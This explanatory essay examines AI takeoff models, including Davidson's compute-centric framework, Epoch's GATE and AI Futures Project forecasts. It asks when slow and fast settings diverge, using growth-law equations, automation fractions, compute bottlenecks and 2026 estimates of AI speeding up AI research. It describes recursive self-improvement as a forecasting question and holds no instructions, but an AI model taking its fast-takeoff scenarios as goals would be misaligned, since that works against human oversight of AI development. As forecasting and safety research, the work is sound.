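# When slow and fast AI takeoff models begin to predict different things

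## What takeoff models calculate, and what counts as a visible difference

AI takeoff is the passage from AI that does a modest share of cognitive work to AI that does all of it and then far exceeds people. Researchers disagree about whether this would take months or decades. Some have tried to make the disagreement precise by building takeoff models, which are computer simulations of AI progress under stated assumptions. A user chooses values for the model's parameters, such as how quickly new research ideas become harder to find, and the model calculates a path for AI capability over the coming years. A slow setting is a set of values that produces a long takeoff, and a fast setting is one that produces a short takeoff. Both can fit everything observed so far, so the practical problem is to work out when their predictions would start to differ, and in which measurements.

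### Inputs, a rule and a loop

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. AI could pass 5% through a few isolated successes, such as driving, and by 50% it might already be transforming the economy.

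The inputs to his model are money, researchers and computing power. Research effort improves algorithms and chips, with diminishing returns, and the better algorithms and chips combine with larger budgets to produce AI that can do more tasks. Greater capability then increases the inputs, because AI that can do research adds to the work of human researchers, and AI that promises large profits attracts more investment.

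Without the loop, the calculation is roughly distance divided by speed. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective training computation as AI able to do 20% of them, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. If that computation roughly triples each year, the gap takes about eight years to close. A more careful version, still without help from AI, gives about 12 years. When AI contributes to research and the economy inside the simulation, the figure falls to about five.

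Part of this loop is already running. According to the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### Four quantities

Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software may achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. A company that also doubled its training computation over those five years would have 20 times the effective compute.

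The automation fraction is the share of a stated set of tasks that AI can do, so its meaning depends on the set. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the AI company Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. That figure covers AI research at one company, and it counts work that AI did, which may be less than it could do. The share for the whole economy could be far lower. Davidson expects AI to take over AI research sooner than other work, and his results depend on which tasks are counted. The median time from 20% to 100% is 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy and 4.3 years for tasks in AI research and development.

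Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. A programmer who uses AI to finish two days' work in one has an uplift of 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares an uplift of 10 to living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Such a speedup is worth more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done per hour as one.

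The pace of progress is how fast AI capability improves relative to a past baseline, and it rises by much less than uplift. Suppose that better algorithms and additional chips each supply half of the growth in effective compute. If the supply of chips grows as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double that growth. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, so the uplift needed is roughly 4 to 9 times. The uplift needed keeps rising as the easier ideas run out, and Cotra's very uncertain estimate for November 2026 is about 10.

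By the same arithmetic and with these even shares, a moderate uplift of 2 for every researcher raises the overall pace by only about a fifth.

### Two questions inside "slow or fast"

People who call a takeoff slow or fast may mean how much AI speeds up research while people still do part of it. Or they may mean what happens once AI does all of the research, when progress could accelerate or fizzle out.

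*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), a response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), distinguishes full automation of AI research from the acceleration that might follow. Davidson describes a loop in which a higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, goes with more AI research labour. That labour adds to total research effort, which raises the score again. METR's findings moved him strongly towards expecting full automation soon, but only moderately towards expecting acceleration afterwards, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress later. He thinks the outcome "could go either way". Even if no acceleration follows, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

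An invented example shows how much depends on what happens after full automation. In two simulated worlds, the efficiency of AI software doubles in the first 12 months, and the worlds are identical during that time. Each further doubling then takes 0.8 times as long as the last in one world and 1.25 times as long in the other. The first ten doublings take about four and a half years in the first world and about 33 years in the second.

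The two answers can combine in any way. AI might write nearly all of a company's code and double its pace of progress, after which a shortage of chips limits further gains. Full automation would then arrive quickly, but progress after it would be slow. Alternatively, AI might contribute little for years because people still have to choose the experiments. Once AI learns to choose them well, each improvement could speed up the next. GovAI finds preliminary evidence that this feedback loop could overcome such obstacles, partly because companies can run AI researchers in very large numbers. The thousands of people now doing frontier research could gain the equivalent of millions of colleagues. This is a reason to take acceleration seriously, but Davidson hesitates over how much those colleagues could do with a limited supply of chips, which the evidence does not settle.

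### Why both settings fit the past

Forecasters calibrate a model by adjusting its parameters until its simulated past resembles the real one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, first calibrated its model to METR's measurements of time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by the time skilled people need for the task. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more calibration targets, revenue and the uplift that AI gives to programmers at AI companies.

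If a fast setting gave clearly higher values than a slow one for a past year such as 2025, at least one of them would have failed this test, so two settings that both pass must follow nearly the same curve up to the present. The equations also keep their curves close for as long as AI does little of the research.

Calibration leaves open the future shape of the curve and the time horizon a milestone requires. Lifland and colleagues report strong disagreement over whether time horizons should grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, leading to "vastly different predictions". The time horizon required is also a matter of judgement, because it can't be found by fitting past data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes how Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. The Automated Coder is the milestone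 at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI for coding. Part of the change came from data, which cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought the milestone required from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

New measurements narrow the range of settings. After METR's assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) kept only the simulated paths on which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. On these paths, the median date for full automation of AI research was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved the forecast later, because the two figures together implied slower growth than was typical of paths chosen on the November figure alone. The forecasts' calibration also warrants caution, because less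 than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%.

### A yardstick for visible differences

Two settings differ visibly when their predictions for the same quantity differ by more than the error in measuring it. For the pace of progress, a factor of 1.5 is a reasonable threshold. The best recent estimate is METR's, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, and would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, each of which is a factor of about 1.5 from the estimate.

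A difference of 1.5 between the settings is a minimum. At exactly that difference, if the measurement matches one prediction, the other is at the edge of the plausible range, and a measurement between the two doesn't show which is right.

In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times as fast. By this yardstick, an observer could tell the 1.8-fold speed-up from no speed-up, but could not reliably tell the 1.3-fold speed-up from either of those.

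*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared AI 2027, a fast takeoff scenario from the AI Futures Project, with what happened in 2025. Progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so the scenario was too fast by a factor of 1.5. By July 2026, further data had raised the figure to about 75%, which reduces the factor to 1.3. The first grading had also produced 75% when it averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. After a year of data, the choice of averaging method was therefore enough to change whether the gap counted as a visible difference.

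How large a difference must be to be visible depends on the quantity being compared. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's time-horizon data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the reanalysis did not test one possible bias, that the harder tasks had stronger human testers. Two settings whose predicted time horizons for a given month differ by a factor of 2 may therefore be indistinguishable on that measure, but a difference in their predicted doubling times could be visible.

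### Three dates

The divergence date is the first date when two settings' predictions for the same quantity differ by more than the measurement error. A modeller can calculate it in advance. In the invented doubling example, it comes at the end of month 12, when the pace in the accelerating world becomes 1.56 times the pace in the other.

Observers can detect the difference only some time after it begins. An observer in the accelerating world who waits for the second doubling to finish has to wait until month 22. Real observers face a similar delay because they need data from several AI models to estimate a pace. Epoch AI, a research group, tests for acceleration using the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so that steady exponential growth appears as a straight line and a faster pace as a steeper one. Companies also use their strongest models internally before the public sees them. Mowshowitz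 (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could have argued for a single jump and an otherwise unchanged trend, an interpretation that the internal models ruled out.

The delay can be long compared with the changes at issue. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by 15 July, almost four months earlier. METR needed access to private data to reach even that tentative conclusion.

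Establishing the cause of a gap can take even longer. Progress may speed up because AI does more of the research, or because a company bought more chips or found a better training method. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that an earlier sign of acceleration on agentic tasks was a single data point, and that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training computation might explain it. METR had far more information by November, but still found that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted from its report allowed "multiple plausible interpretations".

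Even when everyone accepts the measured pace of progress, the forecast depends on what caused the speed-up. In Davidson's account, if AI labour caused it, better AI adds more to research labour than he had thought. Otherwise, research effort must be yielding more progress than expected, as it did when companies expanded reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Both explanations imply a stronger feedback loop, but at different stages, and under either one a shortage of computing power for experiments could still arise later.

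## Why the settings look alike until AI does much of the research

Many takeoff models are based on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity across an economy. Applied to AI, it relates the speed of software progress to the effort that goes into research. A slow and a fast setting can give similar predictions for years because they differ mainly in how much improvements in AI add to research, and the equation multiplies that quantity by AI's weight in research. While the weight is small, even a fourfold difference in that quantity hardly changes the predicted pace.

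### The growth law

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power. The equation is

dS/dt = R · S^(1−β)

where dS/dt is the speed at which software improves, R is research effort, and β describes how fast new ideas become harder to find. Dividing by S gives the proportional growth rate, g = R · S^(−β). If β is 1, software that is twice as good needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. If β is 0.5, it needs about 1.4 times the effort. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* uses this equation with β between 0.3 and 1.

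Research effort comes from people and from AI. A simple way to combine them is

R = H^(1−θ) · A^θ

where H is human effort, A is AI effort and θ is AI's weight, between 0 and 1. At θ = 0.25, adding 1% to AI effort adds about 0.25% to research effort. Suppose that human effort grows at a rate n and that AI effort grows m times as fast as software does. If m is 1, doubling S doubles AI effort, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The value is lower if the extra copies duplicate each other's work, and higher if each copy also becomes more capable.

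Research effort then grows at (1−θ)n + θmg, and the rising difficulty of ideas subtracts βg. So g itself changes, in proportional terms, at the rate

(1−θ)n + (θm − β)g

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relation without assuming a particular formula for combining people and AI.

The dispute is over m, which affects the pace of progress only through the product θm. When θ is zero, m has no effect, so records from years when AI did no research can't be used to estimate m. Similarly, METR considers it infeasible to test its model on data from before 2026 because there was very little automation before 2025.

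### A worked example

In this invented example, software triples every year, so g = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The slow setting has m = 0.5 and the fast setting has m = 2. Both have the same starting point and the same constant values of n, β and θ. The two growth rates then begin to separate at 1.5 × 1.1 × θ, or 1.65θ, per year. After a year the fast pace is about e^(1.65θ) times the slow one, which is 9% faster at θ = 0.05, 1.5 times as fast at θ = 0.25 and 2.3 times as fast at θ = 0.5.

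This shortcut keeps g at 1.1 on the right-hand side for the whole year. In the full equation, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which narrows the gap, but it also adds AI effort, which can widen it. The table shows the speed of progress in the fast setting after one year as a multiple of the speed in the slow setting. Human effort grows just fast enough that, without AI, software would keep tripling each year.

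| AI's weight θ | Shortcut | Full equation, β = 1 | Full equation, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

If the gap between the settings must reach a factor of 1.5 to be visible, nobody could tell them apart at θ = 0.05, however long they waited. The gap levels off at 8% if β is 1 and at 19% if β is 0.5. At θ = 0.25, the gap becomes visible after about 12 months if β is 0.5 and after about 20 months if β is 1.

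The two settings differ less in how good the software is than in how fast it improves. At θ = 0.25, software in the fast setting is only 20 to 30% better at the end of the year. Someone comparing capability levels would therefore notice the split later than someone comparing growth rates, if both measured equally well.

The illustration leaves out computing power for experiments and the probable rise in AI's weight during the year, both of which matter. A rising weight changes research effort directly, by an amount that depends on the ratio of AI effort to human effort.

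### The automation fraction and AI's weight

Forecasters more often discuss the automation fraction, f, which here is the share of AI research tasks that AI does. When a research project needs every one of its tasks and no task can replace another, automation speeds up labour by at most a factor of 1/(1−f), a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Even if AI does its share almost instantly, people still have to do the rest, and concentrating on it gives each remaining task only 1/(1−f) times as much human labour as before.

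The ceiling rises slowly at first. Moving from 10% to 20% automation raises it by an eighth, while moving from 80% to 90% doubles it. Two settings that differ in how quickly AI takes over tasks will therefore also look alike early on.

If research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, and the computing power stays fixed, automation speeds up only the labour. This lowers the ceiling on research output further, to (1/(1−f))^α, where α is the weight of labour. METR's guesses imply an α of roughly 0.12 to 0.35 when the weights of labour and computing power add up to 1.

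| Automation fraction of AI research | Ceiling for labour | Ceiling for research, α = 0.35 | Ceiling for research, α = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.27 | 1.09 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.76 | 1.21 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.85 | 1.43 |

On these assumptions, automating half of AI research would speed up software progress by at most 27%, which is too little to detect reliably. Doubling the pace would take about 86% automation even at α = 0.35, far above the 26% that Anthropic reported for August 2026. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by the autumn, labour matters more than these weights imply, tasks can partly replace one another, or something besides automation contributed.

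How much AI can add to research labour depends heavily on the share of tasks it automates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the maximum multiplier on effective labour as (1/(1−f))^(1/(1−σ)), where f is the share of tasks automated and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law. At the paper's baseline of σ = 0.61, the maximum multiplier is about 6 at 50% automation and about 60 at 80%, but reaching it would take unlimited AI labour.

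Unlike f, the weight θ measures how much further AI effort would add. A company that minimises its costs divides its spending so that an extra dollar buys the same amount of research whichever input it goes to. Cunningham and colleagues show that an input's weight then equals its share of research spending. AI that can do 80% of the tasks but accounts for 5% of the budget therefore has a θ of 0.05. In the extreme case where no task can replace another, AI finishes its tasks and the project waits for people to finish theirs. More AI effort then adds nothing, so θ is zero at any f below 1, and progress speeds up only when AI learns new tasks.

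Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. They assume the share is still low, but it may be rising fast. They cite a July 2026 report from OpenAI that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

### When the loop accelerates

If human effort stops growing, n is zero and g rises only when θm exceeds β. Once AI does all the research, θ is 1 and the condition becomes m > β. Much of the literature writes this as r > 1, where r is m/β, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is below 1, better AI still improves AI, but each round takes longer than the last. The AI Futures Project applies a similar test to research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments.

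Small differences in these numbers have large consequences. In the earlier example of two simulated worlds, if β is 1, r is 1.32 in the accelerating world and 0.68 in the slowing one.

Published estimates cover a wider range than that. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that feedback could overcome the rising difficulty of ideas. Tadepalli's list includes estimates with central values of 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 estimate, based on computer vision, is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

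The data behind such estimates are poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill 2025, Epoch AI) uses the number of published papers on language processing as one measure of research effort. That count misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, which came to language models from computer vision. Staff numbers at AI companies leave out university research. Including universities would probably raise the estimates of r, because research effort there has grown more slowly.

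Tadepalli splits the condition into two parts: AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and its efficiency at the tasks it already does must rise fast enough. With efficiency gains alone, research still has to wait for people to do their tasks, while automating more tasks without efficiency gains spreads a fixed stock of chips over more work. Tadepalli's central estimate of the return on efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, and the return on taking over tasks is 3.45. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the growth rate of time horizons, which forecasters follow closely, would remove almost none.

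Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to present-day research, in which people still take part. They calculate that progress would keep speeding itself up if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that a point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising.

In the notation used here, their estimate means that θm is about 0.6 times β. If θ is 0.3, m must be twice β, and progress will accelerate after full automation. If θ is 0.8, m is only three quarters of β, and progress will slow down once human effort stops growing. Data on the current pace can't distinguish these cases because they determine only the product θm, and forecasting what happens after full automation requires knowing m itself.

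The growth law may also have errors that changing m can't fix. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that it omits the time a company needs to build its next AI using its current one. If that time can't shrink towards zero, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without this happening. In a one-year comparison, the practical effect is a delay, because better software doesn't contribute to research until researchers can use it.

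Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, question whether a single number can describe the state of software. They compare AI agents to robots that can pick only the low apples on a tree. A new agent quickly finds the improvements within its reach and then runs out, so running it twice doesn't produce twice as much. Each new model brings a one-time jump, and lasting acceleration requires each generation to improve the next by more than the previous generation improved it. Frequent releases could make these jumps look like a smooth speed-up, which is a reason not to infer a large m from one fast year.

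### Whether scarce computing power blocks the loop

In a software feedback loop, the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed while AI labour multiplies. The dispute is about how far more labour can make up for the lack of additional chips.

Ho and Whitfill considered an intermediate case in which more labour always helps, though less than it would with more chips. They estimated that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending. Even if AI did all the labour, its weight θ would reach only one third, and the condition for acceleration would become m/3 > β. This divides every estimate of r by three, which puts all of theirs below 1.

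In a stricter version of the objection, research speed has an absolute limit. Economists describe the limit with a parameter called ρ, which is zero in the intermediate case and negative when a shortage of one input eventually stops progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much faster software could improve with unlimited AI labour and today's chips, if labour and computing power have equal weight. Progress could be 2 times as fast at ρ = −1, about 6 times at −0.4 and 32 times at −0.2. Epoch AI had cited a study of American manufacturing that corresponds to −0.4, and argued that a software explosion would end early if AI research were similar.

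Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power at AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated the elasticity of substitution from how each company's computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough for an intelligence explosion to remain possible. If it is below 1, an explosion would require new ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which they consider implausible.

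The two versions of their analysis gave opposite answers. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all. The price of computing fell sharply relative to wages, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages did.

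Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on computing power for research, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong. The assumption also puts the computing power used for training on both sides of the second regression.

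Forethought's article gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck than manufacturing data suggest. More efficient software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. The economic estimates describe adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. However, research staff grew quickly over the same years and may have compensated for the loss, which weakens this last argument.

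The article's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case the bottleneck would matter little in the early stages. But by its formula, a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress about 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0, a difference an observer could easily see.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson says a crux of the debate is whether improvements found in small experiments also work in large models. If they do, AI researchers can make progress with tests that use little compute. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from a few innovations whose benefits grow with scale.

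### An experiment that could measure the bottleneck early

Before AI does most of its research, a company could measure the bottleneck by randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and computing power and comparing the improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues propose this design, and Ho and Whitfill suggest randomising computing budgets. Because human labour would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead. A still cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

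An experiment would have to vary labour by a large factor to tell the values of ρ apart. By the formula in Forethought's article, doubling labour with fixed computing power makes research 1.38 times as fast at ρ = −0.4 and 1.41 times as fast at ρ = 0, and no realistic experiment could separate those results. With ten times the labour the figures are 2.4 and 3.2, and with a hundred times they are 3.9 and 10. Few companies could hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but companies could run a hundred times as many AI agents on tasks agents already do well.

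Such a trial would show how far θ can rise when chips are scarce. Estimating m also requires comparing otherwise similar teams that receive AI models of different capability. Testing whether small-scale discoveries carry over to the largest models would be harder because, as Ho and Whitfill note, it takes enough computing power for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

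## Simulations driven by computing power: Davidson's model and Epoch's GATE

Turning the growth law into a forecast requires budgets, a starting date and a rule for how much computing power AI needs for each task. Davidson added these in the Full Takeoff Model in 2023, as did Epoch AI in 2025 in GATE, which also simulates the world economy. In both models, slow and fast settings can produce different automation fractions years before they produce different rates of progress. But the setting with the slower takeoff sometimes automates its first tasks sooner.

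### How Davidson's model turns computing power into automation

Davidson's best guess is that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Training one able to do 20% of them would take 10^32 FLOP, so the gap between the two is a factor of 10,000. The model's code sets further thresholds, such as 10^30.6 FLOP for 5% of tasks and 10^33.7 FLOP for 50%, and interpolates between them.

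In each period, the effective compute of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. AI takes over a task only if there is also enough computing power to run the AI at the scale required. For example, Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* says that if people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion a day before it can replace them. In the simulation, people then move immediately to the tasks that AI can't yet do.

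*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes three equations that convert these inputs into output: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each combines physical capital, human labour and effective compute.

In Davidson's model, investors "wake up" to AI's potential when it can do 6% of the tasks in the economy, and spending on chips and research begins to grow faster. By then AI can do about 20% of AI research tasks. On Davidson's best-guess settings, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks by about 2036 and all of them by 2040.

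### Ten thousand runs

Most of the model's inputs are very uncertain, so a single run is of limited use. Epoch AI programmed the model for Davidson, who was then at the funder Open Philanthropy. It also did a Monte Carlo analysis, running the model many times with parameter values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents results from 10,000 such draws, and from a second set that assumes full automation needs less computing power.

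In the main analysis, the median date for AI that can do all cognitive work is 2045. The median time for AI to go from being able to do 20% of the cognitive tasks involved in producing goods and services to being able to do all of them is 3.6 years. Both figures leave out runs in which full automation doesn't arrive by 2100. Davidson's own summary of the model gives 2.9 years for the same interval.

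Epoch also published an analysis of which parameters matter most, though it calls this analysis "superficial". In other runs of the model, the parameters' effects differ widely. Lowering the computing power needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP moves the date of full automation from 2040 to 2032. Raising the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year moves it to late 2034. Faster growth in chip spending after investors wake up has a much smaller effect. In an updated version of the model, raising that growth from 19% to 40% a year shortens takeoff by about four months.

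The compute gap between 20% and 100% automation has the most direct effect on the length of takeoff. If full automation needs 10^39 FLOP and the gap is seven orders of magnitude, takeoff lasts about 8.6 years. If full automation needs only 10^32 FLOP and there is almost no gap, takeoff lasts just over nine months.

### Why a slow setting can start ahead

The gap also changes what an observer would see before takeoff begins, because the code spaces all the thresholds, including those below 20%, in proportion to it. Suppose a forecaster thinks the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more computing power than Davidson thought, but accepts his estimate for 20% automation. The thresholds change as follows.

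| Share of cognitive tasks | Davidson's best guess (FLOP) | Hardest tasks need 1,000 times more (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

The threshold for 5% falls about twelvefold, and investors in the simulation wake up roughly 2.5 years sooner, although the forecaster learned nothing about the easiest tasks. This is hard to defend as a claim about the world. If the lower thresholds stay where they were, the early dates don't move and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson chose the shape of the curve partly for convenience. He expects the distance from 1% to 20% to be at least about as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, but the code doesn't space them that way.

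Early automation can be evidence for either a slow or a fast takeoff, depending on which quantity the forecaster holds fixed. If two settings require the same computing power for full automation, the one with the wider gap reaches 20% automation sooner but has the longer takeoff. AI that can do a fifth of all tasks unusually early would then be evidence for a slow takeoff. If the two settings instead give the same AI capabilities today, a wider gap puts full automation further away, so a quick rise in the automation fraction would be evidence for a fast takeoff.

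Davidson holds the requirement for full automation fixed when he concludes that a faster takeoff means full automation arrives later, because earlier AI does less to speed up research. This conclusion depends on changing one parameter at a time. The obstacles that make hard tasks slow to automate might also make it harder for AI labour to replace human labour in research. The model produces a slower takeoff and a later date for full automation if the gap widens to seven orders of magnitude, research tasks become poorer substitutes for one another, and developers can't trade training computation against the cost of running AI.

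### How new data moved the dates

By 2025, the model's inputs were out of date. Davidson's settings assumed that effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, but Epoch's measurements implied about 12-fold. Computation for the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Without any help from AI, effective compute would take ten years to grow by four orders of magnitude at Davidson's rate, but less than four years at the measured rate.

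A re-run of the model in early 2025 used the faster growth rates and a new starting point. It assumed that the AI systems of late 2024, trained with about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's estimates put 1% and 100% automation about six orders of magnitude apart, so full automation would need around 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Together, the two changes moved the projected date of full automation from 2040 to late 2028.

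The start of takeoff moved by almost as much, with AI reaching 20% automation in 2026 instead of 2036. The time from 20% to full automation fell from about four years to between two and three, so the new inputs changed the date of takeoff much more than its length. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, reports that updated versions of Davidson's model give median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

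Only part of this shift comes from measurement. Growth in training computation is fairly well known, but the 2.5% figure is a judgement, and any value from 1% to 10% counted as reasonable in the re-run. That range is enough to make the re-run's three settings differ from the start.

In the central setting, growth in computing power and algorithms slows somewhat over the decade as costs rise. The aggressive setting starts from 10% automation in 2024, has no slowdown, and narrows the gap between 1% and 100% automation to 4.5 orders of magnitude. The conservative setting starts from 1% automation and widens the gap to eight orders of magnitude. Its algorithmic efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, and its growth in training computation falls from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year by the early 2030s.

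| Setting | AI research tasks AI could do in 2024 | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 2025 | autumn 2026* | end of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 2026 | end of 2027 | 2027–28 |
| Conservative | 1% | 2028 | about 2034* | 2035–36 |

Asterisks mark rough calculations from the settings and Davidson's automation curve. The other dates come from the published results, which give a range of 2025 to 2028 for reaching 20%.

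In 2024 the automation fraction already differed tenfold across these settings, but nobody could measure it well enough to choose between them. An observer who could detect only differences of at least 20 percentage points could tell the aggressive and central settings apart by the end of 2025, when AI can do more than a third of AI research tasks under the aggressive setting and about 10% under the central one. The same observer could tell the central and conservative settings apart by the end of 2027, when the fractions are 50% and roughly 15%.

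The early dates depend on the questionable lower part of the automation curve. With the re-run's new inputs, AI's share of research tasks in Davidson's interactive model jumped to about 20% in 2025, largely an artefact of the curve's shape. The dates for 50% and 100% automation are less affected.

Differences in the pace of progress between the settings appear much later. In the central case, AI barely speeds up progress in 2026 and 2027, even though it can do between a fifth and a half of the research tasks. Progress accelerates sharply only in 2028, when the automation fraction passes 80%, and then runs five to ten times faster than ever before. Effective compute grows by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, compared with five between 2022 and 2028. An observer who waited for the pace to change would have less than a year's notice of full automation.

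A real sprint would probably be slower than the simulated one. The model includes a one-year delay before new chip designs enter production, but no delay for training and releasing a new AI system. Simulated companies therefore seem to benefit from each better algorithm immediately, without first having to finish a training run as real companies do.

Events in 2026 fit the central setting's automation fraction better than its pace. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 is close to the central path and well below the aggressive one, which reaches about 45% by then. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's figure counts the work AI did rather than all the work it could do. But METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by the autumn is hard to reconcile with a model in which this much automation has almost no effect. Either partial automation helps more than it does in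 the model, or much of the acceleration had another cause.

### GATE adds an economy and investors who look ahead

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, keeps Davidson's link between effective compute and automation but represents the economy in more detail. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three modules.

The first turns investment into effective compute by adding chips and by improving chip designs and algorithms. Rapid expansion is expensive, because a new chip factory takes about two years to build and the supply chain is hard to enlarge.

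The second module divides effective compute between training AI and running it. More training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more compute for running AI provides more AI workers for each task. The third module combines AI workers, human workers and physical capital to produce the world's output, part of which pays for further investment.

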